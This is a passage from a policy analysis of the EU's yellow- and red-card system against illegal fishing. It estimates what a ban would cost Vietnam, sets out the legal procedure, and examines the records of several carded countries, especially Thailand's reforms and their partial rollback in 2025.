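- Farmed shrimp and pangasius, a catfish, account for 93 million. The ban would not cover them, but the report assumes that they would lose 10 percent of their EU sales value through a damaged reputation, slower customs checks and missed tariff cuts under a new trade agreement.

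The total equals 37 percent of Vietnam's seafood exports to the EU in 2019 but less than 6 percent of its 8.6 billion dollars in seafood exports worldwide. Kim and Lim's average fall of 83 percent would be far too high for Vietnam, because about 70 percent of the seafood it sold to the EU was farmed.

The World Bank's figure for wild-caught seafood may be too high, because it is based on the EU refusing all of it, including products made from other countries' catch, which a red card does not cover. In 2019 Vietnam imported tuna worth 417 million dollars, mostly as raw material for its export factories. The Commission can also limit a ban to a single stock or species if the country's failures concern only that one.

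The report does not estimate how much other markets could absorb, but its trade figures from after the October 2017 yellow card give some idea.

| Vietnamese exports, US$ million | 2017 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-caught seafood to the EU | 415 | 372 | −10% |
| Farmed seafood to the EU | 1,066 | 925 | −13% |
| Wild-caught seafood to the United States | 414 | 532 | +29% |
| Wild-caught seafood to Japan | 601 | 812 | +35% |

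The 2019 figure for wild-caught exports to the EU leaves out 15 million dollars' worth of surimi, a fish paste, which the estimate of 387 million includes.

More than three quarters of the fall in Vietnam's seafood sales to the EU came from farmed products, which need no catch certificate. The World Bank attributes a long decline in pangasius sales to bad publicity about how the fish is farmed. In 2017, the year of the yellow card, the French retailer Carrefour stopped selling it in several countries. Anyone who compared Vietnam's total seafood exports before and after the card would have blamed the card for much of the fall in farmed sales.

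The United States and Japan together bought $329 million more wild-caught seafood from Vietnam in 2019 than in 2017. That increase equals 85 percent of the trade that an EU ban would put at risk. It suggests that Vietnam could redirect much of its catch within a few years, although part of the growth came from processing imported fish.

Tuna would be easier to sell outside the EU than clams and other bivalves. American buyers increased their purchases of Vietnamese tuna by about 90 million dollars in those two years. The EU bought 62 million dollars' worth of Vietnamese bivalves in 2019, while the United States and Japan together bought only 22 million.

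If other buyers took 70 percent of the 387 million dollars' worth of wild-caught seafood at prices 10 percent lower, exporters would recover about 244 million and lose 143 million a year. Adding the 93 million for farmed products, a ban would cost Vietnam about 236 million dollars a year, roughly half of the headline estimate. These percentages are only an illustration, and the redirected fish could also lower the price of what Vietnam already sells elsewhere.

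The World Bank also expects that a ban lasting two or three years would shrink Vietnam's wild-catch fishing and processing by at least 30 percent. It shows no calculation for this, and the EU bought only about 12 percent of Vietnam's marine product exports in 2019. A loss that large would be easier to explain if other buyers followed the EU, and the Bank warns that the United States, Japan and South Korea might also restrict Vietnamese seafood.

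## Moving from warning to ban: dialogue, inspections and deadlines

Vietnam has had a yellow card since October 2017, and the Commission has neither imposed a ban nor withdrawn the warning. The IUU Regulation permits this because it sets the order of the steps that lead to a ban but not how long any of them may last. The Philippines had its yellow card lifted after ten months, while Saint Kitts and Nevis has had one since December 2014.

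### The steps and who decides them

| Step | Who decides | What the country can do |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Commission | Answer questions and fix faults before any public warning |
| Yellow card (Article 32) | Commission | Dispute the evidence in writing or offer an action plan |
| Extension | Commission | Report progress and receive inspectors |
| Red card (Article 31) | Commission, assisted by a committee of national officials | Correct the faults and report what it has done |
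| Listing (Article 33) | Council, by qualified majority | Continue its reforms while the ban applies |
| Removal (Article 34) | Council, by qualified majority | Prove that it has corrected the faults |

The informal dialogue can take months or years. According to IUU Watch, the Commission usually chooses countries that matter to the EU's seafood supply. In early 2016 IUU Watch reported that most countries in such talks had made the main reforms without needing a card, though outsiders can't easily check this.

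To issue a yellow card under Article 32 (current text on EUR-Lex), the Commission must give the country its reasons, all the supporting evidence and an explanation of the consequences of a red card. It must send the notice by more than one route and try to confirm that it arrived, so a government can't easily claim it never received the warning. The country may rebut the evidence, ask for more information or submit a plan. Articles 31 to 38 don't entitle it to a hearing before an independent body, so the Commission both brings the case and judges the reply.

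Article 32 gives the country "adequate time" to answer and "a reasonable time" to fix the problems, but doesn't specify how many months. In practice, the Commission proposes an action plan and evaluates progress for at least six months. It can then extend the warning if, according to Popescu and Chahri, the country is making progress on the agreed measures but needs longer to finish.

If the country doesn't fix the faults, the Commission may issue a red card. A committee of officials from the member states assists the Commission, but ministers vote only later, on whether to list the country. The EU market can close before that vote because a separate provision, Article 18, requires member states to refuse fish whose catch certificate comes from a red-carded flag state. The Commission can also delay the ban to give traders time to adjust, as it did when it gave Sri Lanka a red card in October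 2014. The full ban didn't start until mid-January, so that companies could complete existing contracts.

A qualified majority in the Council means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Council can act only on a proposal from the Commission, so a member state that wants to ban a country's fish can't start the process itself. A listing has no expiry date. Removing a country from the list requires the same majority, and the Council must also consider whether the country's reforms are "capable of achieving a lasting improvement".

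The regulation also contains two quicker tools. Under Article 36, the Commission can take emergency measures against a country whose rules undermine those of a regional fisheries body. It can close EU ports to the country's vessels for up to six months and then renew the closure. Affected member states have ten working days to refer the decision to the Council, which can overrule it within a month. Article 37 covers individual vessels on the EU's IUU vessel list, so the EU can act against a known offender without waiting years for its flag state to reform. Listed vessels can't sell fish to the EU, and foreign ones can't refuel or change crew in EU ports except in an emergency.

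### What a listing forbids besides imports

Article 38 contains eleven measures, and only the first concerns imports. Most of the others cut ties between the listed country and Europe's fishing industry. Besides the bans on buying its vessels or moving ships to its flag, EU companies may not export fishing vessels to the country or make private deals to fish in its waters. Member states may not authorise charter agreements with it for their vessels. EU owners who already have fishing vessels on its register must ask within two months to have them removed.

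The Commission must also propose ending any fisheries agreement with the country if the agreement allows termination over IUU fishing, and it may not negotiate a new one. Under these agreements the EU pays a government to let European vessels fish in its waters, so a country that loses its agreement loses this income even if it sells no fish to Europe. The Council ended the EU's agreement with Comoros on these grounds in 2018.

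### South Korea, the Philippines and Taiwan

South Korea received a yellow card in November 2013, after some of its distant-water vessels had fished illegally off West Africa. IUU Watch credits the government with four changes:

- It rewrote the law on its distant-water fleet to match international requirements.
- It opened a centre that follows the fleet in near real time in every ocean.
- It put a vessel monitoring system (VMS) on all of its roughly 300 distant-water vessels.
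- It improved its programme for placing observers on board.

The Commission lifted South Korea's card in April 2015, after 17 months. South Korea had also been under pressure from the United States, which named it over illegal fishing in January 2013.

The Philippines received its yellow card in June 2014, mainly because its law was out of date and its controls were weak. In February 2015 it adopted Republic Act 10654, which amended the national fisheries code and raised fines steeply. The Commission lifted the card in April, on the same day it lifted South Korea's.

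IUU Watch's *Map of EU carding decisions* presents the two countries as successes for cooperation with the Commission. Both responded quickly, but the Commission lifted the Philippines' yellow card about two months after the new law, too soon for anyone to know whether higher fines had changed what fishers did at sea.

Taiwan took much longer. The Commission warned it in October 2015, and in July 2016 its legislature passed three laws, including a new Act for Distant Water Fisheries that took effect in January 2017. The act allows fines of up to NT$30 million (roughly a million US dollars) for serious offences by the largest vessels. Taiwan also set up a 24-hour monitoring centre and increased port inspections and observer coverage.

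The Commission lifted Taiwan's card in June 2019, almost two and a half years after the act took effect. In the Philippines, a new law had been enough for a quick release. The Commission may have wanted to see Taiwan apply its law first, or it may have become stricter since 2015.

### Vietnam's nine years under a yellow card

Commission inspectors had visited Vietnam four times by October 2023. Tuoi Tre News' *EC initially acknowledges Vietnam’s efforts in combating IUU fishing* (2026) describes the fifth visit, in March 2026. The team went to Ho Chi Minh City and two provinces and reviewed fisheries law, fleet management, vessel monitoring, seafood tracing and punishment of offenders.

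Fernando Andresen Guimaraes, the Commission official who led the visit, told Vietnam's prime minister that the country was on the right track. The team noted that 99 percent of the vessels that need a vessel monitoring system (VMS) now had one. The Commission kept the yellow card anyway and sent Vietnam 38 recommendations.

Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed an action plan in response on 10 August, with the aim of getting the card lifted in 2026. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Pêche INN* (2026) sets out its main requirements:

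- Officials must check the VMS of every vessel that needs one whenever it enters or leaves port.
- They must record the port calls of all vessels at least six metres long in an electronic tracing system.
- They may not issue a certificate of origin if the vessel's data are missing or invalid.
- They must check every company that processes high-risk species such as tuna and swordfish for Europe, and resolve any mismatch between its raw fish and its output.

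By 30 September, Vietnam counted 31 of the 38 recommendations as done and was still working on five. It disputed the other two, arguing that they did not suit local conditions or its legal system, Tuoi Tre News reported.

Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Pêche* (2026) reports government figures showing that Vietnam had registered all 80,003 of its fishing vessels that are at least six metres long. However, 5,586 vessels still did not meet the requirements for fishing, and the authorities considered 2,961 to be at high risk of breaking the rules. Another 1,247 were off the register but might still exist, and any that do can keep fishing without appearing in the official records.

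Vietnam has 27,520 vessels of 15 metres or more to control, far more than South Korea's 300 distant-water vessels. Of these, 282 have no vessel monitoring system (VMS), which is nearly as many vessels as in the entire Korean distant-water fleet.

A VMS is also little use if the crew turns it off or nobody acts on its data. On 19 November the agriculture and environment ministry wrote to the leaders of the coastal provinces about problems they had been slow to fix. According to Báo Đầu Tư's *Xử nghiêm tập thể, cá nhân để kéo dài vi phạm IUU* (2026), these included lost VMS signals and a backlog of unpunished violations. The ministry also told the provinces to discipline officials whose lax management had allowed serious violations to continue.

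Foreign authorities were still seizing Vietnamese boats in their waters, although the government reported in October that the number had fallen sharply. Some of the patrols Dung ordered were meant to cover overlapping maritime zones, where Vietnam and a neighbour may disagree about whether a boat is trespassing.

Vietnam first expected a sixth inspection in October, then in November. On 19 November the ministry was still preparing for further sessions with the inspectors. There was no sign of a decision either way by 4 December, when Báo ảnh Việt Nam reported the ministry's latest appeal to the provinces.

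The condition for an extension helps explain the stalemate. As long as Vietnam keeps making progress, the Commission has a reason not to issue a red card, but it can't lift the yellow card until Vietnam fixes the remaining faults. The Commission may also want to avoid straining a growing trade relationship, though this isn't stated in any published document.

### Countries that received a red card

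| Country | Yellow card | Red card | Removal from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belize | November 2012 | November 2013 | December 2014 |
| Sri Lanka | November 2012 | October 2014 | June 2016 |
| Guinea | November 2012 | November 2013 | October 2016 |
| Cambodia | November 2012 | November 2013 | Still listed |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | December 2014 | May 2017 | Still listed |
| Comoros | October 2015 | May 2017 | Still listed |
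| Cameroon | February 2021 | January 2023 | Still listed |
| Trinidad and Tobago | April 2016 | September 2023 | Still listed |

Popescu and Chahri report that three countries came off the list after 13, 20 and 35 months, but do not name them in the text. Those periods match Belize, Sri Lanka and Guinea, in that order, if counted from the Commission's red card. Counting from the Council's listing gives shorter periods. Belize, for example, was on the list for about nine months, from March to December 2014.

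Belize had handed its vessel register to a private company, and the Commission suspected that dishonest owners were using the country's flag to avoid stricter controls. After the ban, the government took back the register, removed vessels with a record of IUU fishing and policed the rest more closely. It could do much of this by administrative order, without inspecting thousands of small boats.

Sri Lanka had more trade to lose. Before the ban, it sold the EU about EUR 74 million of fish a year and was one of the EU's main suppliers of fresh tuna and swordfish. It tightened its fisheries law, raised penalties and put tracking equipment on its high-seas fleet. The ban was probably a strong motive, but a new government also took office in January 2015, just as the ban took full effect.

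Guinea took almost three years to get off the list. It was dealing with an Ebola epidemic for much of that time, so its slow progress is weak evidence of how strongly the ban affected it.

Cambodia received its yellow and red cards at the same time as Belize and Guinea but is still on the list. It has relatively little to gain from reform, because most of its catch comes from rivers and lakes, and freshwater fish needs no catch certificate. The ban has now lasted 13 years. It keeps the catch of Cambodian vessels out of Europe but has not produced the reforms the Commission wanted.

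Lost trade can't explain all the differences in how countries responded. Belize was also a small exporter, yet it was the quickest to get off the list. Comoros and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines also let foreign owners use their flags and could have cleaned up their registers as Belize did, but they remain under a ban. A government is more likely to act if reform is easy and it would lose a lot of trade under a ban, but domestic politics can still decide whether it does.

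### Short or open-ended deadlines

A short deadline makes the threat of a ban more believable, but it can also lead to a ban on a country that is making real reforms. If the Commission had given every country 12 months, South Korea would have received a red card five months before its yellow card was lifted. Taiwan would have received one after passing its new law but before the law took effect.

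An open-ended deadline has the opposite problem. Kiribati's yellow card lasted four years and eight months, longer than any other that the Commission has lifted. Seven of the eight yellow cards now in force have already lasted longer than that, all except Senegal's, which was issued in May 2024. Those seven countries probably had harder problems from the start, so the delay itself may not be what keeps them from reforming. But they have good reason to doubt that a red card is close.

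The Commission waited more than seven years before it issued Trinidad and Tobago a red card, which shows that a ban can still follow a long delay. Other governments could conclude from this that they should not rely on endless extensions, or that they can expect several years before anything happens.

A five-year limit would not have affected any country that the Commission has released from a yellow card. It would have forced a decision on Trinidad and Tobago in April 2021 and on Vietnam in October 2022. But a fixed limit might tempt governments to put off reform until the last year. And if the Commission didn't want to ban a major supplier, it might lift the card early.

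The Commission could instead set deadlines for individual tasks and reserve the red card for countries that miss the deadlines for important ones. Its action plans already list separate tasks, and Vietnam can report how many of its 38 it has completed. But a count gives every task equal weight, so 31 finished tasks could include many easy ones while illegal fishing continues.

### Public or private warnings

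The regulation requires the Commission to publish the list of non-cooperating countries but not the yellow cards. Article 32 requires it only to notify the country concerned, but the Commission chooses to publish the yellow cards in the EU's official journal and on its website.

Publicity makes a warning stronger. Importers may start looking for other suppliers, which gives exporters a reason to press their government for reform. Ministers also find it harder to leave the problem to a fisheries department with little power. In Vietnam, the heads of 22 coastal provinces and cities are now personally accountable for the results in their areas.

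But publicity also turns the card into a diplomatic issue. In October Dung told the foreign and trade ministries to use Vietnam's trade offices in Europe to help the Commission recognise the country's progress. In November a deputy chair of the National Assembly asked Spain to lobby the Commission and other EU governments to lift the card, and the Spanish side agreed to help, according to VOV's *Tây Ban Nha sẵn sàng cùng EU thúc đẩy gỡ thẻ vàng* (2026). Spain has no vote on a yellow card but would have one if the Commission proposed to list Vietnam.

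A private warning lets a government change its rules without appearing to give in to foreign pressure. It also lets the EU back down without public embarrassment, which makes the threat easier to ignore. The Commission starts with private talks and issues a public card only if they fail. Countries with a yellow card are therefore mostly ones that didn't change their rules after private talks, so their record probably makes the whole procedure look less effective than it is.

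### How much technical help to give

Some governments lack the staff or equipment to do what the Commission asks, however much they fear a ban. By the end of 2015, more than 55 developing countries had received technical help through EU programmes. During the March inspection, Guimaraes promised Vietnam continued support.

EU help with reforms makes the threat fairer, because a country has a real chance to comply before it loses access to the EU market. It also gives the Commission better information, since advisers who work with a fisheries agency can see which systems work. But help can weaken a deadline, because a government can blame its delays on equipment that hasn't arrived, and the EU may hesitate to ban a country whose reforms it is paying for.

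Technical help is most useful when a country lacks equipment or training. Belize mainly needed to take back control of its register, which depended on a political decision. Vietnam has already put a VMS on nearly all of its larger vessels. Most of the remaining work falls to provincial officials, who have to keep unfit boats in port, investigate lost signals and fine owners who break the rules.

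## Thailand from 2015 to 2026: warning, reform, release and partial reversal

The EU gave Thailand a yellow card on 21 April 2015 and lifted it less than four years later. Vietnam, another large seafood exporter, has been under one for nine years. While under its card, Thailand replaced its fisheries law, required tracking equipment on its larger vessels and started checking them as they left and entered port. But in September 2025 the Thai parliament voted to loosen some of these rules.

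The reasons for Thailand's reforms are harder to establish than the reforms themselves. During the same years, the United States, foreign journalists and seafood buyers pressed the country over forced labour on fishing boats. The government behind the reforms had also come to power in a military coup and could make law by decree.

### Thai fisheries before the card

When Commission inspectors first visited in 2011, Thailand was still regulating its fisheries under a 1947 act. They returned in 2012 and in October 2014. *EU–Third Country Dialogue on IUU Fishing*, by the law scholars Naiki and Rakpong (2022), describes these visits in detail. The inspectors found that the Department of Fisheries had no vessel monitoring system (VMS) to track Thai vessels abroad and could not continuously monitor foreign vessels in Thai waters. They also found that the 1947 act did not provide adequate penalties.

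These gaps also affected fish that Thai vessels hadn't caught. Thai factories get most of their wild-caught fish from other countries' waters, through a complicated network of Thai and foreign fleets. Without position records, neither the authorities nor the factories could prove that the fish had been caught legally.

In its decision to issue the yellow card, the Commission named these main faults:

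- Thai officials did not properly control landings, and logbooks lacked necessary information.
- Thailand had no VMS.
- Its records for tracing fish through the supply chain were unreliable.
- Its law was outdated and poorly enforced, with penalties too low to deter anyone.
- It had not ratified the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, a treaty on fish that move between national waters and the high seas.

At that point Thailand belonged to only one regional fisheries body, the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC).

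*Driving Improvements in Fisheries Governance Globally* (2022), by EJF, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF, gives further examples from the decision. Some Thai vessels were working without valid licences, and some applicants had obtained catch certificates with wrong information. Thai officials had no legal power to inspect foreign vessels in port or turn them away. The EU fisheries commissioner at the time said that "illegal fishing is almost totally allowed". One person interviewed for the report recalled that "there weren't a lot of rules that could be breached".

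### Two new laws in one year

After the October 2014 visit, Thai officials expected a card and hurried to produce a new Fisheries Act. It appeared in the Royal Gazette, the official journal, on 28 April 2015, a week after the EU issued the card. Naiki and Rakpong write in one passage that the act responded to most of the EU's comments, but in another that it addressed none of them directly. They are clear that it left out many of Thailand's international obligations. The act lasted less than seven months.

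Within about a week of the card, the prime minister issued a public order against IUU fishing, and officials began drafting a stronger law. That law, the Government of Thailand's *Royal Ordinance on Fisheries B.E. 2558 (2015)*, was dated 13 November 2015. It took effect the next day and replaced the new act, according to *Highlights of Thailand's New Fisheries Legislation* (2016) from the Royal Thai Embassy in Copenhagen.

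The government could move this fast because the cabinet can issue a royal ordinance in an emergency before parliament debates it. It used this kind of decree again for later changes. In June 2017 it amended the ordinance and, among other things, redefined a stateless vessel to include one that changes its flag mid-voyage (Government of Thailand, 2017). The *Emergency Decree Amending the Thai Vessels Act* (Government of Thailand, 2018) followed in March 2018. Officials set out the details in about 100 ministerial decrees and announcements.

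Naiki and Rakpong question whether an elected government would have moved as fast. Critics in Thailand suspected the military government of using fast-track laws to avoid public scrutiny.

### Tracking, port checks and observers

Under the ordinance, every commercial fishing vessel with a gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) of 30 or more must carry a working VMS and keep a logbook. Small-scale boats, about 60 percent of the registered fleet, don't need a VMS. The ordinance also requires small boats to stay near the coast and bars commercial vessels from fishing within three nautical miles of it.

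More than 80 full-time officers and 120 other staff at a new Fisheries Monitoring Centre follow the vessels' signals. A separate command centre, set up in 2015, coordinated policy and dealt with the EU.

The Commission recommended ports as the best place for a full inspection because officials can check the vessel, gear, catch and crew together. Thailand responded with a "port-in port-out" system that requires vessels to report each departure and arrival. After a visit by EU officials, Thailand moved the documents to an online database to make forgery harder.

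The system is still running. In the IOTC's *Report of Implementation for the year 2025* (2026), Thailand describes how several agencies divide the work:

- The Department of Fisheries checks the fishing licence and logbook.
- The Marine Department checks the vessel's registration and its licence as a ship.
- Two labour agencies take part in inspecting the crew's working conditions and employment.

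Thailand told the IOTC that these inspections are random, so a vessel can report a trip without getting a full check. Sources differ on the number of inspection sites. Naiki and Rakpong count 32 ports, while EJF and its partners count 30 centres and 19 smaller inspection points.

Thai vessels working abroad must also carry observers, though accounts differ on when this began. The campaign groups say the first observers went to sea in July 2016, after training that began in 2015. Naiki and Rakpong date the first group, 42 officials on tuna vessels, to 2018.

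An electronic system introduced in 2017 traces fish from the vessel through the port to the factory and issues catch certificates. In 2019 the US development agency, USAID, judged that it could store complete and consistent records. Captains can still enter the wrong catch, but officials can now compare the entry with the vessel's track and the weight landed.

### Licences, fines and treaties

By July 2018, Thailand had identified and sanctioned 1,098 commercial-sized vessels without fishing licences. Officials could also seize a vessel's catch and gear, suspend its licence for up to 90 days at a time or revoke it.

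The new fines were much heavier than before and rose with the size of the vessel. These are the amounts for a licensed Thai vessel that breaks the rules of a foreign country or a regional fisheries body:

| Gross tonnage | Fine in baht |
|---|---|
| Under 60 | 2–10 million |
| 60 to under 150 | 10–20 million |
| 150 or more | 20–30 million |

If five times the value of the catch is more than the fine, the offender has to pay the larger amount instead. The top fine of 30 million baht was worth about EUR 750,000.

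Most offenders evidently paid far less. Naiki and Rakpong count 4,448 cases between 2015 and July 2018, with fines totaling just over 400 million baht, an average of about 90,000 baht (roughly EUR 2,400) per case. The Department of Fisheries reported more than EUR 3 million in fines on the overseas fleet in 2018 alone, so a few large cases probably account for much of the total.

Thailand also joined several international agreements after the card:

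- the Port State Measures Agreement in 2016
- the UN Fish Stocks Agreement in 2017
- the Southern Indian Ocean Fisheries Agreement in 2017
- the International Labour Organization's Work in Fishing Convention in 2019, as the first country in Asia

The Commission had complained that Thailand was not a party to the Fish Stocks Agreement. The labour convention has less to do with the card, because the IUU Regulation sets no rules on working conditions.

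### The figures before and after

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial fishing vessels | 25,002 (2015) | 10,376 (2020) |
| IOTC obligations met on time | 31% (2013) | 98% (2020) |
| IOTC obligations met in content | 40% (2013) | 92% (2020) |
| Fishing vessels found breaking the law, according to the labour ministry | 544 (fiscal year 2018) | 7 (fiscal year 2026) |

The fleet shrank by 58 percent in five years. EJF and its partners suggest that fewer vessels may mean less IUU fishing. That is plausible, but some of the fall could come from the government deregistering vessels that had already sunk or left. The remaining vessels could also fish harder.

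The IOTC scores show that Thailand became much better at meeting its reporting and control duties, but they cover only a small part of its fleet. In its latest report to the IOTC, Thailand counted only seven vessels with tracking equipment, all longer than 24 metres. The scores therefore provide little evidence about the thousands of vessels that fish closer to home.

Other indicators are less useful. No Thai vessel was on a regional fisheries body's list of IUU vessels before the card, so having none listed since then can't show progress. In 2020, Thailand received the top score on a UN indicator for applying international agreements against IUU fishing, but that indicator is self-reported by governments.

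Staffing increased, and by the time of the campaign groups' report, more than 4,000 officers were working on monitoring and enforcement. There is no comparable total for inspections before 2015, so the rise in prosecutions could reflect more checks as well as more serious enforcement.

None of these figures measures the amount of fish in the sea, and the campaign groups caution that it is hard to link ecological changes to the cards. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a fisheries plan for 2023 to 2027, more than three years into the period it covers. A government spokesperson said declining fish resources and illegal fishing were still among the industry's problems, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

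### Other pressures on Thailand

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | The army takes power |
| June 2014 | The United States moves Thailand to Tier 3, the lowest rank in its annual report on human trafficking |
| January 2015 | Thailand loses its EU tariff preferences |
| March 2015 | The Associated Press exposes slavery on boats supplying Thailand's seafood trade |
| April 2015 | The EU issues the yellow card |
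| November 2015 | The Royal Ordinance takes effect |
| 2016 | The United States moves Thailand up to the Tier 2 Watch List |

Foreign newspapers began reporting on forced labour in the Thai seafood industry before the card. The stories worried supermarkets, which might be selling fish caught by captive workers. In 2014, Western retailers and Thai processors formed a joint task force to clean up the shrimp supply chain.

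SeafoodSource's *Thai Parliament passes controversial amendments to Fisheries Law* presents the 2015 reforms as a response to both the American downgrade and the EU card. The downgrade was in the United States' ranking of countries on human trafficking, while the EU card concerned control of fishing. The same port inspection could serve both purposes, because a team that boards a vessel to check its catch can also question the crew.

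The loss of tariff preferences makes the trade figures harder to interpret. Three months before the yellow card, Thailand lost the lower duties that the EU had charged it as a developing country, which made Thai seafood more expensive for European importers. Naiki and Rakpong call the card the direct cause of the major fall in exports between 2015 and 2019. But they also mention the lost preferences, a disease among farmed shrimp and Thailand's move into other markets, and they don't separate these effects from the card's.

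The government had its own reasons to act. It had taken power by force and wanted to improve its image at home and abroad, and a visible campaign against illegal fishing could help. Opponents had few ways to slow the campaign down.

### How much the card itself explains

The timing is good evidence that the card mattered. Commission inspectors had been pointing out faults since 2011, but Thailand did not finish a new fisheries law until it expected a public warning. The prime minister reacted within about a week of the card, and the government had a much stronger law in force within seven months.

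The content of the reforms also suggests that they were a response to the EU. The ordinance covered most of the faults listed in the Commission's decision, and the port checks followed the Commission's advice. An American trafficking report would have given Thailand little reason to join the Fish Stocks Agreement or issue electronic catch certificates. The inspectors kept up the pressure by going to Thai ports to check how the new systems worked.

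Naiki and Rakpong argue that the EU's expertise and monitoring mattered alongside its market power. They also point out that the EU added labour conditions to its recommendations, although its formal decision didn't mention them, and that this increased the pressure for reform. Thailand did not dispute the Commission's legal case. (Whether the EU should have this much influence over another country's law is a separate question.)

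Trade losses alone probably do not explain such a large reform. The EU bought only about 6 percent of Thailand's fishery exports by value in 2019 and 2020, although more trade was at stake in 2015, before the decline. Even then, a red card would not have applied to farmed shrimp or to tuna caught by other countries' vessels. Thai officials probably worried more about how other buyers would react.

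In interviews with researchers for EJF and its partners, government officials in Thailand and Belize stressed the damage to their countries' reputations. The campaign groups conclude that the card sped up change, even where some of it had already begun. However, they set out to document cases where cards had led to improvements, and they acknowledge that how much the card contributed varies from change to change.

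The card probably explains most of the timing and design of the fishing reforms, but it explains much less of the labour reforms, which the United States, journalists and buyers had been demanding for their own reasons. If the government had not been able to legislate by decree, the same warning might have led to a later or weaker law.

### The release in January 2019 and the doubts about it

By November 2018, Thai officials sensed that the EU would soon lift its yellow card. A delegation visited the European Parliament and heard mostly favourable comments on Thailand's work against illegal fishing. The criticism was about poor working conditions and the sustainability of Thai fishing, both of which the officials saw as the next stage of reform.

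The Commission lifted the card on 8 January 2019. It praised Thailand's new law, remote tracking and port inspections, and said the authorities now had "all the necessary policies in place". The Commission was judging laws and control systems, and did not claim to have measured how much illegal fishing remained.

Even on fishing, Thailand's record was mixed. In 2018 the IUU Fishing Index, which ranks countries by their exposure to IUU fishing and their response to it, scored Thailand poorly on its vessels' compliance with regional rules but well on its duties as a port state.

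The doubts about labour were more serious. Human Rights Watch had reported in January 2018 that forced labour was still widespread in the Thai fleet, and criticised the inspections. In one year the government reported inspecting 474,334 fishery workers without finding a single case of forced labour. That is hard to believe, because journalists and researchers kept finding victims in the industry. Workers may also say little to inspectors when the captain is nearby or nobody on the inspection team speaks their language.

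Thailand had tightened its labour law during the card period. Vessel owners faced a fine of about EUR 20,000 for each illegal worker on board, and a special section of the criminal court handled fishing cases. A 2019 act put the new labour convention into Thai law, but Naiki and Rakpong found gaps in the rules on sleeping quarters, sanitation and social security. Most crew members are foreigners, who don't receive full social security benefits and can't use all the remedies open to Thai workers.

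The Commission acknowledged that its regulation does not cover labour conditions, so it had no formal basis for keeping the card because of them. It could only hope that better control of vessels would also help their crews.

More recent labour figures look very good. In August 2026 the labour minister, Chulaphan Amornwiwat, told the EU's ambassador that the number of fishing vessels breaking the law fell from 544 in fiscal year 2018 to 7 in fiscal year 2026. Thairath's *Chulaphan Discusses with EU Ambassador Highlighting Thailands Model Success* (2026) reports that inspection teams now use Burmese, Khmer and English interpreters.

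The interpreters address a real weakness. But the minister did not say how many inspections were carried out alongside the figures of 544 and 7, the fleet had shrunk, and almost two months remained in the 2026 fiscal year. A drop this large could come from better behaviour, fewer checks or inspectors who miss abuse.

### The industry's case against the rules

Commercial fishing companies had complained about the reforms for years. The National Fisheries Association of Thailand, which represents the large-scale fleet, argued that fishing was no longer profitable. It called the paperwork and costs excessive and the penalties both too harsh and ineffective, according to SeafoodSource's *EJF cautions that proposed rollback of Thai fisheries reforms*.

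The complaint about harshness has some basis. The owner of a vessel of 60 gross tonnes faced a fine of at least 10 million baht for breaking the rules abroad, even if the catch was worth little, and a fine of that size could ruin a small company. But the average fine in the first few years was below 100,000 baht, so most owners who broke the rules did not face ruin. The association's claim about profits is harder to assess, because the association has a direct interest in looser rules, and because prices and fuel costs also affect earnings.

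The Department of Fisheries sided with the industry. Its director-general, Bancha Sukkaew, said the changes would raise fishers' incomes and reduce Thailand's reliance on imported fish by increasing the catch, according to The Maritime Executive's *Thailand's legal reforms could bring back bad old days for fishing*.

By now Thailand had an elected parliament, and the industry found support across the parties. In February 2024, lawmakers unanimously passed eight draft amendments at their first reading. The Environmental Justice Foundation (EJF) identified 18 worrying changes in the proposals. Lawmakers later altered 15 of them, so the version that finally passed was milder than the industry had hoped.

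Labour unions also welcomed some of the improvements. But the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) and other groups warned that the remaining changes could worsen labour abuse. They wanted the government to publish the final draft without delay.

The House of Representatives approved the bill in December 2024. The Senate accepted 70 sections but rejected one that would have allowed fishing at night with lights and fine-mesh nets. This sent the bill to a joint committee, and campaign groups used the delay to warn of a new yellow card. According to SeafoodSource's *Bill that would roll back Thailand’s fisheries reforms stalls in parliament*, the groups argued that about 60 percent of Thailand's seafood trade goes to markets that have or plan strict transparency rules.

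The committee reached a compromise. The Senate approved it on 16 September 2025 and the House a day later.

### What the 2025 amendments loosen

According to EJF, which opposed the bill, the main changes are:

- Vessels may again transfer fish to one another at sea, a practice called transshipment.
- Penalties for IUU fishing are lower.
- Seafood processing plants have fewer labour safeguards.
- Vessels may use lights to catch fish at night with fine-mesh nets, under certain conditions.

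Transshipment saves fuel because a fishing vessel doesn't have to return to port with each catch. It also weakens the port checks at the centre of the 2015 reforms. A carrier can mix fish from several vessels before an official sees any of it, and the crews that caught it can stay at sea for months without meeting an inspector.

On 29 August 2025, Thailand issued a separate regulation that stopped requiring a vessel monitoring system (VMS) on support and transport vessels. If this exempts carriers that collect fish at sea, officials will have no independent record of where those carriers went. It may not exempt them, because the law that Thailand quoted to the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) in June 2025 still required a VMS on carriers used for transshipment.

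The most contested change is to Section 69 of the ordinance. The section had banned night fishing with purse seines, nets that encircle a school of fish, if their mesh was smaller than 2.5 centimetres. Wipatayotin (2025), in *Fisheries Act revised amid objections*, reports that the amended version allows such nets at least 12 nautical miles from shore, in designated zones and with a minister's approval. Researchers must review the effects every two years.

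These nets mostly target anchovies, but the lights also attract the young of larger species, and the fine mesh catches them before they can breed. Piya Tetyam, who leads a federation of small-scale fishers, called the change a loophole that brings back gear banned in 1983. He said it would benefit only about 175 commercial vessels, while small-scale fishers depend on the fish that survive to adulthood. The Department of Fisheries' own earlier research had found damage to fish larvae.

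The department replied that it had kept the ban and added a controlled exception. Whether the exception stays small will depend on the minister who grants permits and on how seriously officials take the research.

### Which changes are in force

After the September vote, the bill still needed royal approval and publication. The Thaiger's *Parliament passes Fisheries Act amendment; concerns over marine conservation* reported at the time that it had not yet appeared in the Royal Gazette.

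It has evidently become law since then, because in July 2026 The Active, a news site of the broadcaster Thai PBS, referred to the ordinance as amended in 2025. It is less clear how far officials apply the softer penalties. In its March 2026 report to the IOTC, Thailand still quoted the fines from the 2015 and 2017 ordinances, though it may have reused an older text.

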